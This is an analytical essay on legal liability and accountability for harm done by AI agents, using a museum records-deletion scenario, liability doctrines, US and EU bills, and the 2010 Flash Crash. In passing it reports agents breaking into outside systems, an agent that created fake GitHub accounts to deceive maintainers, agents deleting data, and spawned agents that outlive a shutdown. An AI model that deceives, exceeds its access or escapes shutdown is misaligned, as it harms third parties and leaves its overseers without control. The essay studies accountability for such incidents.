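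Outside pressure seems to have made more difference than knowing who was responsible. In seven incidents, a company had harmed users of its own system and there was a response. The authorities held the company to account in three of them, in some cases under existing trade or data law. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Richards and colleagues also suspect that organisations get better responses than individuals do. Microsoft wrote a blog post when its chatbot Tay published racist messages in 2016, but it opened an investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation. Two cases can't establish a pattern, though these fit the rest of the evidence.

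Most of these parties had not agreed beforehand to answer for anything, so the study doesn't test advance naming directly. But it gives little reason to expect that a register of owners would work by itself. The history society would need somebody, such as the trustees or a regulator, who could make the museum's manager reply.

### Agents whose owner has gone

An owner may leave, change jobs or die while the agent keeps running. Naming a role solves the simplest case, because the next collections manager takes over responsibility for the agent with the job. If the post is vacant, the duty can pass to the director until somebody fills it. A named individual is harder to replace, so Schiavi's version needs a rule for transferring responsibility.

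Organisations can also lose track of agents. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents "agent sprawl" and recommends issuing every agent's identity from one central system, which also lets the organisation withdraw identities it no longer needs. Agents are harder to track when they can start other agents. Reid and colleagues describe how somebody may shut down a supervising agent while the agents it started keep running unnoticed. They recommend that a shutdown automatically extend to these agents, that each have a fixed lifespan in case the shutdown doesn't reach it, and that the platform limit how many can run at once.

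In all these cases, the agent's authority could expire unless somebody renews it, as with Terminal 3's monthly credential. A payroll agent whose authority had expired couldn't make the next payment, so staff would have to run the payroll by hand. That is inconvenient, but better than letting an agent without an owner transfer money. If an agent controls something like the temperature of a museum store, a sudden stop could do damage, so the organisation would also need somebody ready to take over.

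Regular renewal also helps when the owner is still there but the agent is no longer the one they approved, because its model, instructions or stored memory has changed. An interviewee in Nguyen and colleagues' study asked whether a developer who had set a model's initial parameters was still accountable after the model had been learning on its own for six months. An owner who has to review the agent before renewing its authority can at least answer for a recent decision to approve it.

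Outside organisations, there may be no successor. Someone who runs an agent at home can lose interest in it while a prepaid server keeps it going. The company that hosts the server or the model could switch the agent off, but it didn't set the agent's task and may know nothing about it.

### Agents from several organisations

When agents belong to different organisations, each agent can have a fully accountable owner while nobody is accountable for what the agents do together. In the three-agent version of the museum's case, each owner can give a good explanation of their own agent's rule, but none of them is responsible for answering the society's question of why nobody noticed that the rules together would destroy its records.

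The museum could have taken on that question, because it hired the other two and could have required them to disclose their rules. Where no participant is in charge, Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations agree beforehand on their obligations, how they will settle disputes and divide liability, and a joint incident response plan. They should also test their agents together and tell each other when something goes wrong. The company that runs a shared marketplace is the natural candidate to answer for the agents' combined behaviour, because it can impose such terms on everyone who trades there and may be the only party able to see how the agents interact.

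Such an agreement can also protect the individual owners. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer equipment, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent has been negotiating for days and checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Everyone knows who owns the agent, but the seller now expects to be paid. If the marketplace had required a cooling-off period, the owner could have cancelled the purchase before it became final.

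Each of the ten trading firms could also name an accountable owner, and after the collapse each owner could truthfully explain why their firm's sale was sensible. The exchange could have answered for the overall pattern of sales if its rules had made it responsible beforehand. On the open internet, agents meet without an exchange or any other common authority, so nobody can assign that responsibility.

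## Liability without proof of fault

A named owner can explain why the agent deleted the parish registers, but the history society will get money only if somebody is liable for the loss. Such claims are usually based on negligence, which fails if everyone took reasonable care. Other kinds of liability require less proof, and what the victim must still prove largely determines which incidents each kind covers.

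### Where negligence and computer-crime law fall short

To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable kind of harm, and that this failure caused the loss. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* suggests that as break-ins by AI agents become more frequent, it will be harder to call them unforeseeable. OpenAI has said that its agents affected dozens of outside parties, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. Under California's AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

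Carelessness is harder to prove. The society would probably lose against the careful version of the records firm, even if it could show that agents often delete the wrong files. If the firm had been less careful, most of the evidence would be in its own records. Negligence law can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out that a company's safety tests can later be used as evidence that it knew of a risk and released the system anyway.

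When an agent breaks into a computer, prosecutors and victims can also consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Its main offences require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), the former Justice Department official Kiran Raj says that an agent's intention would be hard to attribute to the company behind it. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could still face liability under a provision on recklessness if it disabled an agent's safeguards and left it connected to the outside world. But that provision covers reckless damage only if the unauthorised access was intentional. The Indian Express reports that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program breaks in without human direction.

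The CFAA is even less useful against harm done through authorised channels, because the museum's agent had a valid login and anyone may fill in a public tip form. In the closest US ruling, on 5 August 2026, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a CFAA claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on agents that act unprompted.

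The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they had reason to know that their agent could hack and left out reasonable safeguards. Victims would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, but they would still have to prove a kind of fault, and the museum's agent did no hacking.

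A contract can give some victims an easier claim, because breaking a promise often makes a party liable even if it was careful. In a case from July 2026, an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to make it look as if other people supported its malicious contribution to a real project. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate claim. But the people the agent tried to deceive had no contract with the institute. The history society has an agreement with the museum, so its claim might depend on whether the museum promised to keep the scans or only to take reasonable care of them.

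### Vicarious liability

Three other kinds of liability don't require the victim to prove that the party who pays was careless.

| Kind of liability | Who pays | What the victim must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness, causation and loss |
| Vicarious liability | The employer | An employee's wrong in the course of the job, causation and loss |
| Strict liability | Whoever carries on the risky activity | That the rule covers the activity, causation and loss |
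| Product liability | The manufacturer, and sometimes others in the supply chain | A defect, causation and loss |

Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) considers how US law on vicarious liability might apply to AI agents. That law generally covers employees but not independent contractors, and courts tell the two apart by the contract and by how much control the employer has over the worker. The museum hired the records firm as a contractor, so the firm, which controls the agent, would be in the employer's position.

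An AI agent can't legally be careless, so a court would have to ask whether a human archivist who did the same thing would have been careless. If so, the firm would have to pay even though its own precautions were reasonable. Vicarious liability can therefore cover a case in which no human was at fault, but it is less useful when a competent person would have done the same as the agent.

Employers can also escape liability if an employee was on a purely private errand, but an AI agent seldom has private errands. When OpenAI's research agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics system, it was still looking for the information about medicine spending that OpenAI had asked for.

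*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and proposes treating whoever deploys a model as though they had taken its actions themselves, in criminal as well as civil law. If a crime requires intent, the court would consider whether the AI had it. One commenter replies that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the stitches, but treating the owner as having bitten the victim deliberately would be absurd. Another says that US authorities rarely prosecute a company for a single act by an ordinary employee. These are good reasons to reject criminal liability of this kind, but they don't count against making the deployer pay compensation.

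Gabison and Xian point out that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and that current AI agents can't genuinely agree to anything. A court might hesitate to stretch the old rule to cover them, although a legislature could do so by statute.

### Strict liability for operators or developers

In the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compares AI developers, with some hesitation, to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but is responsible for the missing lock. Under the traditional rule in English-speaking countries, a tiger's owner normally has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. A similar rule covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The victim must prove that the animal or activity caused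 the harm, but precautions are no defence.

A legislature that wanted such a rule for AI would have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to warrant it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has written a model bill for US states that covers only catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, they could sue within six years of discovering the injury, and contracts that made others cover the developer's liability would be void. The registers would fall well outside this rule, as would nearly every incident so far. A rule broad enough to include them would also cover the careful records firm, and perhaps a teenager whose agent tidies a shared photo album.

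Who should be liable is a separate choice. A common approach is to choose the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian say this often points to the developer, because users may be unable to recognise a fault in an agent or change how it works. But in the museum case, the records firm could have added a recovery period at little cost, and the developer might not have known that the firm was using its model on archives. Operators seem the better choice for harm that depends on permissions, and developers for harm from tendencies the model shows whoever uses it.

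Developers and operators could share the risk by contract once the law has settled who is initially liable. Gabison and Xian note that developers may resist this liability because they can't anticipate how customers will use their systems. The history society isn't a party to that contract, so it needs a rule that gives it a claim regardless of what the companies have agreed.

Strict liability still requires proof of causation. Investors who lost money when the ten trading firms all sold would have to persuade a court that a particular firm's sale was a cause of their losses.

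### Product liability

US law recognises three kinds of product defect: manufacturing mistakes, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Product liability is usually strict, but Gabison and Xian point out that the test for design defects can resemble negligence, because courts may compare the product with existing safer designs. The history society might argue that a safe agent would move files to a holding area before deleting them. This argument would fail against the developer if the agent already had that option and the records firm had turned it off.

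It is also unclear whether software is a product. It has features of both goods and services, and people harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims over the design of a chatbot app, Character.AI, go ahead on the basis that the app was a product. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute says courts would assess defects by looking at human control, safety and security measures, and testing before release. Those factors would make claims more predictable, but they also concern how carefully the developer worked, so a victim might have to prove much the same things as in a negligence claim.

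### The European Union's new rules

The EU has rewritten its product liability law to cover digital goods. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 directive. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

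Suppose that the museum is in the EU and that the folder belonged to a private person who had stored the only scans of family letters there. The owner could sue the provider of the AI system, and the claim would proceed roughly like this:

1. The owner presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets.
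2. The owner must prove that the system was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court takes into account how the system learns after release and how it can be expected to affect connected products.
3. The court presumes a defect if the provider withholds evidence, if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
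4. If the system was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes causation.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the owner need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whatever the owner has shown to be likely.

The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A provider would struggle to use it for mistaken deletions now that the Replit and PocketOS incidents have made the risk known, even though agents are unpredictable. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

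The presumptions are meant to reduce the burden of proving causation, so *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* seems too pessimistic in concluding that this burden puts a remedy out of most claimants' reach. How much they help will depend on what courts accept as "excessively difficult", and a claimant may still need to pay an expert to show that a defect is likely. The presumption based on broken safety rules will also have less effect until the AI Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems apply.

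The narrow range of victims and losses the directive covers is a bigger limitation. Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, so the history society could not. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property and the destruction of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. An investor who lost money in the ten-agent collapse would get nothing, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

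In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people with other claims. The proposal kept the requirement of fault, but would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Future of Life Institute argued that requiring fault would undermine claims about general-purpose AI, and recommended strict liability instead. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying that it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. For now, an organisation such as the history society has to rely on national law, which often means proving fault.

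### Proposals in the United States

Congress has several liability proposals before it but has enacted none. The most direct is in the SAFE AI Act, a proposal from two Democrats and a Republican that would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the December draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

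That clause fits cases where no person chose the harmful act. If it imposes strict liability, a victim would need to prove only that the model acted, that its developer didn't intend the action, and that the action caused harm. The history society could then claim against the developer, even though the records firm set up the login. If courts also allowed a defence of reasonable safeguards, the claim would be much closer to negligence.

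The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that claimants could sue developers over unsafe designs, missing warnings and broken warranties, or under strict liability. They could use circumstantial evidence of a defect if such defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. A company that deploys an AI system could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the company's own actions make it liable. This is a sensible way to handle missing or bankrupt developers, because the victim still has a defendant who can pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, also requires foreign providers to register.

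A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Claimants normally have to describe a reasonable alternative design, but the draft would waive that requirement if the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable".

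Other proposals would protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would exempt a developer that had published its safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harm, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims already struggle to find a defendant when nobody intended or recklessly risked the harm, so this exemption would leave them worse off. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes instead that companies remain liable under ordinary law even when they comply with new safety rules.

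### A wrongdoer hidden within a known group

A victim sometimes knows that one of several parties caused the harm but can't prove which. California's courts have dealt with this twice in ways that could matter for AI agents.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns toward a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet, and since neither could, Summers was entitled to recover his full damages from either of them.

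In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell attributed her tumour to DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and Sindell could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The court let her sue a group of manufacturers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the drug her mother took.

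Suppose a victim loses $1,000,000 and sues three companies with 50%, 30% and 10% of the market. The companies with the other 10% have closed or can't be found.

| Defendant | Market share | Pays only its own share | Pays a scaled-up share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500,000 | $555,556 |
| B | 30% | $300,000 | $333,333 |
| C | 10% | $100,000 | $111,111 |
| Total | 90% | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

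If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim is left $100,000 short. A court could avoid this by dividing the whole loss among the three, but California's supreme court decided in 1988 that no company should pay more than its own share. If company B is also bankrupt, the victim gets $600,000.

Both doctrines help when the wrongdoer can't be identified, but they still require wrongdoing. Both hunters in *Summers* had been careless, and Sindell alleged that all the manufacturers had sold a defective drug. Suppose an unidentified agent used the storage company's public form to delete the registers, and a tracing search produced 200 possible accounts. At least 199 of their owners would have had nothing to do with the deletion, so it would be unfair to make every owner prove their innocence. *Summers* would fit better if three known operators had all carelessly requested the deletion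 and the company had lost the record of which request took effect.

Market share is a poor measure of responsibility for AI agents because the agents differ in their models, instructions and permissions, so they don't all carry the same risk. All DES made to the same formula carried the same risk, so a company's share of sales was a reasonable estimate of its share of the harm. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to apply market share liability to handguns, partly because gun makers' products and sales practices differed too much.

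Suppose that vendors X, Y and Z handle 50%, 40% and 10% of agents' tasks. X's and Y's agents destroy something valuable once per million tasks, and Z's do so 20 times per million. Over 10 million tasks, X's agents would cause five such losses, Y's four and Z's 20. Z's agents would cause 69% of the losses, but if vendors paid according to their share of tasks, Z would pay for only 10%. That is unfair to X and Y, and it gives Z little reason to improve.

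Measuring size by revenue, customers or computing power instead wouldn't correct this. Weighting the measure by each vendor's rate of harmful incidents could, but that would require reliable incident figures for every vendor, and the rates also depend on how operators set up their agents. Nobody has sales figures for models that people download and run at home. The doctrine might suit a narrower case in which several companies host identical copies of one model with the same known defect and the logs don't show whose copy caused the harm.

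### Agents that combine at run time

When agents from several firms work together, even a complete list of the firms may not reveal who assembled the system. Srinivasan describes a coordinating agent from company X that passes part of a task to an agent from company Y, which in turn calls on one from company Z. No person chose that combination. If the harm comes from how the three interacted, several familiar rules become difficult to apply:

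- Product liability law has rules for companies that supply parts and companies that assemble them, but these assume that somebody chose the parts in advance. It is unclear whether company X assembled a product whose parts its agent picked while working.
- Vicarious liability depends on finding the principal who authorised the work, and the chain of authority becomes unclear once agents delegate to other firms' agents.
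- Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable, but they need a record of what passed between the agents to work out what each one contributed.
- AB 316 stops each company from blaming its own AI's autonomy, but it doesn't determine which of the three should pay.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require verifiable agent identities and logs of these handovers. Lawmakers would also choose how to divide liability: full liability for each developer, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

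The presumption would give victims an obvious company to sue, and that company can restrict which other agents its own agent may use. But the presumption needs a coordinating agent, and in the three-agent version of the museum's case, the agents never delegated anything to one another. Proportional fault would give the society nothing if all three rules were sensible. Full liability would help only if the law made the developers or operators liable without fault. They could then divide the bill among themselves.

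### Making the AI system itself answerable

Some AI agents might have no owner left to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then harms somebody, no responsible person can be found. The paper suggests that the law could treat the agent itself as the defendant.

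Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as their model. A claimant can sue a ship as well as its owner, who may be in another country or hidden behind several companies. The authorities can hold the ship in port, and if nobody defends it in court and pays the claim, the court can have it sold. None of this requires anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues see legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate, so an AI system could be sued without having the right to vote. A court could then seize the money the system operates with or order somebody to shut down its software.

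A ship is easier to seize than an agent because it is valuable, exists in only one place and must eventually enter a port. Anyone with a copy of an agent's software can restart it elsewhere, and an agent may own nothing. Leibo and colleagues recognise part of this problem and propose giving each agent a stable address, through registration or a cryptographic identity. A court could seize more if the law also required an agent to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance before making contracts.

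The main objection to making artificial agents legal persons is that a company could use one to avoid its own liability. It could set up an agent with $10,000, let it do something that might cause $10 million of damage, and leave the victims to sue the agent. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons as liability shields. They were responding to the European Parliament, which had asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The Commission did not propose such a status.

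Maritime law supports the objection too, because it also lets owners limit what they pay. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, its owner asked a US court to limit its liability to about $92,000, roughly the value of the recovered lifeboats plus fares and freight charges. The proposal is therefore much safer if the agent is an additional defendant and its owner, developer and operator remain liable as before. It would then matter only when none of them can be found or can pay, which is the problem Leibo and colleagues wanted to solve.

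Commenters on the forum post about no-fault liability discuss another penalty for AI systems: banning everyone from running a model and its close relatives for a period after it commits a serious offence. This would reduce the developer's profits and could also apply to downloadable models. But it would shut down products whose makers had done nothing wrong, and it wouldn't compensate the victim.

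### Deterrence, over-deterrence and firms that can't pay

Strict liability affects how often companies use a risky technology, as well as how carefully they use it. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50,000 a year but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance each year of destroying records worth $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, twice the saving. Under negligence law, a careful firm doesn't have to pay for that loss, so it will use the agent. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $100,000 a year, so it would leave the job to people.

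The same rule can also prevent useful work. Suppose the firm's customers gain another $80,000 a year from the agent that the firm can't charge them for. The total benefit of $130,000 now exceeds the expected loss, but the firm would gain only $50,000 and have to pay $100,000, so it still doesn't use the agent. Senator Cynthia Lummis based the RISE Act, a 2025 bill that would give transparent developers some protection from lawsuits, on a related concern. VentureBeat reports that the bill's findings describe a patchwork of liability rules that discourages investment. Uncertain rules can discourage investment, but clear strict liability would also reduce the uncertainty.

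In practice, liability may put too little pressure on companies, because many victims never sue. The chief executive of Hugging Face has said that he doesn't plan to sue OpenAI over the break-in, and the Philadelphia police would have little damage to claim for. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls it inadequate and in some respects perverse as the only way to govern the most advanced AI, and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand. Society depends heavily on those developers to discover the risks of their own models, so a rule that gave them legal protection for not knowing those risks would be especially harmful. This is a good argument for strict liability over negligence, because a company that has to pay whether or not it knew of a risk gains nothing by avoiding safety tests.

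No liability rule works well on a firm that can't pay. If the firm in the example owns only $1 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $10,000 a year and it will use the agent even under strict liability. One commenter on the forum post predicts that individuals would set up a limited company just to run their agent. Some of the US proposals would make the developer liable as well as the operator, which gives the victim another party to claim from.

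Compulsory insurance is another answer, and most countries already require it for drivers. An insurer would have to charge the small firm at least $100,000 a year to cover the expected loss, so the firm would face the full cost of the risk. Insurers can also refuse cover or charge more if an operator lets its agent delete files without a recovery period. Some underwriters at Lloyd's already insure businesses against errors by their AI systems, but others are withdrawing. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

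One reason for caution is that many firms use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays for about one a year and can cover it by charging each firm a $100,000 premium. If all 100 firms' agents run on one model and tend to fail together, the insurer may pay nothing for 99 years and then owe $1 billion at once. The average annual loss is the same, but most insurers could not survive the bad year without limiting their cover or buying insurance of their own.

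Compulsory insurance also works only if operators buy it. Somebody who runs an agent anonymously from home probably won't, and even if they do, a victim who can't identify the operator can't identify the insurer either. These victims would need a compensation fund that pays without requiring a defendant, like the funds many countries have for people injured by uninsured drivers.

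## Remedies that need no responsible party

Funds for the victims of uninsured drivers are one of several remedies that start when a certain kind of harm occurs, whether or not anyone has agreed on a cause or found a culprit. Someone still has to arrange the remedy beforehand and decide who will pay for it.

The museum and its storage company could have arranged several such remedies. The company's software would halt all permanent deletion if one login deleted far more files in an hour than usual. Deleted files would stay in a holding area for 60 days, and depositors could have them back without arguing about whose mistake it was. The museum would tell depositors within a day when something of theirs went missing, and pay for a search for other copies. If there were none, the depositor would receive a fixed sum from a fund to which all the storage company's customers contributed. These arrangements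 would work equally well whether a stranger's agent had sent the deletion request, three sensible rules had combined to cause the deletion, or the records firm had been careless.

Some laws already require remedies without first identifying a responsible party. Under EU data protection law, an organisation must tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk, even if it did nothing wrong. Since October 2024, UK banks have normally had to reimburse customers, up to £85,000, for payments that fraudsters tricked them into sending. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. This is harm through an authorised channel, because the customer approved the payment. The banks must reimburse the customer even if nobody finds the fraudster, but the rule only covers fraud, so a payment that an AI agent sent by mistake wouldn't qualify.

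Where no such rule exists, victims of AI incidents seldom seem to get much compensation. *What Comes After Harm?*, by Xiao, Zou and colleagues, used a language model to classify what followed 1,060 incidents in a public collection. The party responsible made a statement in 51% of them, and companies removed content or recalled a product in 11%. Victims received compensation in 6%, while fines, dismissals and other penalties followed about 11%. The collection relies on news reports, which miss private settlements, so the true rate of compensation may be higher.

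### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented precedent comes from financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. Much of the trading was automated, and the orders went through ordinary market channels.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is the official account. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main passages. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall in prices. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

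The seller used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The algorithm sold faster when trading became heavier, even if other firms were only reselling contracts they had just bought. By 2:45, it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half, according to Senate subcommittee testimony by the SEC's chair, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010). Some individual shares moved much further. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50.

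Schapiro attributed the one-cent prices to stub quotes. Dealers who had to offer a price but didn't want to trade would post an absurd one, such as an offer to buy at a penny, assuming nobody would ever trade at it. Many investors had told their brokers to sell at the best available price if a share fell below a certain level, and once the real buyers had gone, that price was a penny.

### Cancelling trades by a price rule

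After the market closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% above or below the security's last price as of 2:40. More than 20,000 trades in 326 securities met this test. Nobody yet knew why prices had collapsed. Two weeks later, Schapiro was still presenting six working hypotheses and could not completely rule out hacking or a typing error.

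To apply the rule, the exchanges needed only the time of each trade and two prices. For a share that had last traded at $40 and soon returned to that price, it worked like this:

| Sale price | Fall from $40 | Result | Seller's loss per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | Almost 100% | Cancelled | None |
| $16 | 60% | Cancelled | None |
| $17 | 57.5% | Stands | $23 |
| $30 | 25% | Stands | $10 |

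Any fixed threshold treats somebody harshly, and this one was harsh on sellers in the position shown in the third row. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many more trades at badly depressed prices were not cancelled.

The cancellations also hurt some buyers. Schapiro acknowledged that some people had taken a real risk by buying in the panic and then lost their reward. They could even end up worse off than if they had not traded. Suppose a trader bought a share at $10 and resold it at $35. If the exchanges cancel the purchase but not the sale, the trader owes somebody a share and has to buy one at $40, losing $5 instead of making $25.

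Traders knew about this danger at the time. Some firms' automated systems had shut themselves down, and FOW lists possible cancellations among the factors those firms weighed when deciding what to do next. The prospect of cancellation may therefore have kept away some of the buyers the market needed. The exchanges had not fixed the threshold in advance, and this is an argument for doing so. CME Group (2010), which operates the E-mini market, called for uniform standards set beforehand, and that September the SEC (2010) approved clearer rules on which trades exchanges would cancel.

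### Trading halts

The E-mini market already had an automatic halt. Its software checked whether a cascade of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, six index points in either direction. If so, it stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders. An auction then set a new starting price. The halt came at 2:45:28, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

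CME Group credits its trading halt with bringing buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because they found that some reported prices for a large fund tracking the S&P 500 had been increasingly delayed, and that the recovery began immediately after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports started to be labeled as late. The halt may have ended the crash, it may have helped to correct the data, or the timing may be a coincidence.

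Market-wide trading halts also existed for shares, but the Dow's fall of 9.16% from the previous day's close was too small to trigger them. The exchanges soon proposed a halt for individual shares, and the SEC (2010) approved it on 10 June. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause for five minutes. This safeguard was in use more than three months before the regulators published their official explanation of the crash on 30 September.

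The SEC later approved a replacement that keeps trades within a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* gives the band's width as 5% either way for the more heavily traded shares and 10% for others. This looks like a better remedy than cancellation, because it prevents one-cent trades, so no buyer has a purchase cancelled.

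### The dispute about the cause

The official report emphasised the large sale and the nervous market. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

CME Group disputed even the large sale's role. It argued that the orders were legitimate and made up less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of the large sale took place while prices were rising. These figures weaken the case against the investment company but don't refute it, because a small share of sales can matter a great deal when hardly any buyers are left. CME Group also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

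Suspicion fell on high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before. They found that these firms' trading followed price changes in the same way during the crash as before it, while slower market makers' trading did not. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The crash was therefore possible without the fastest traders doing anything unusual, just as ten trading agents can together bring down a price even when each acts sensibly.

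Prosecutors later named a suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. British police arrested him in April 2015. Sarao had been spoofing, which means placing large orders to move the price and cancelling them before anyone could accept. According to the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Even then, the Los Angeles Times said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

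Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and in their data such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without him, he could not have foreseen it. But they can't rule out that some firms' software reacted to his orders, because the algorithms are secret and nobody can rerun the day. His later guilty plea doesn't settle whether he caused the crash, since a person can manipulate a price without causing one.

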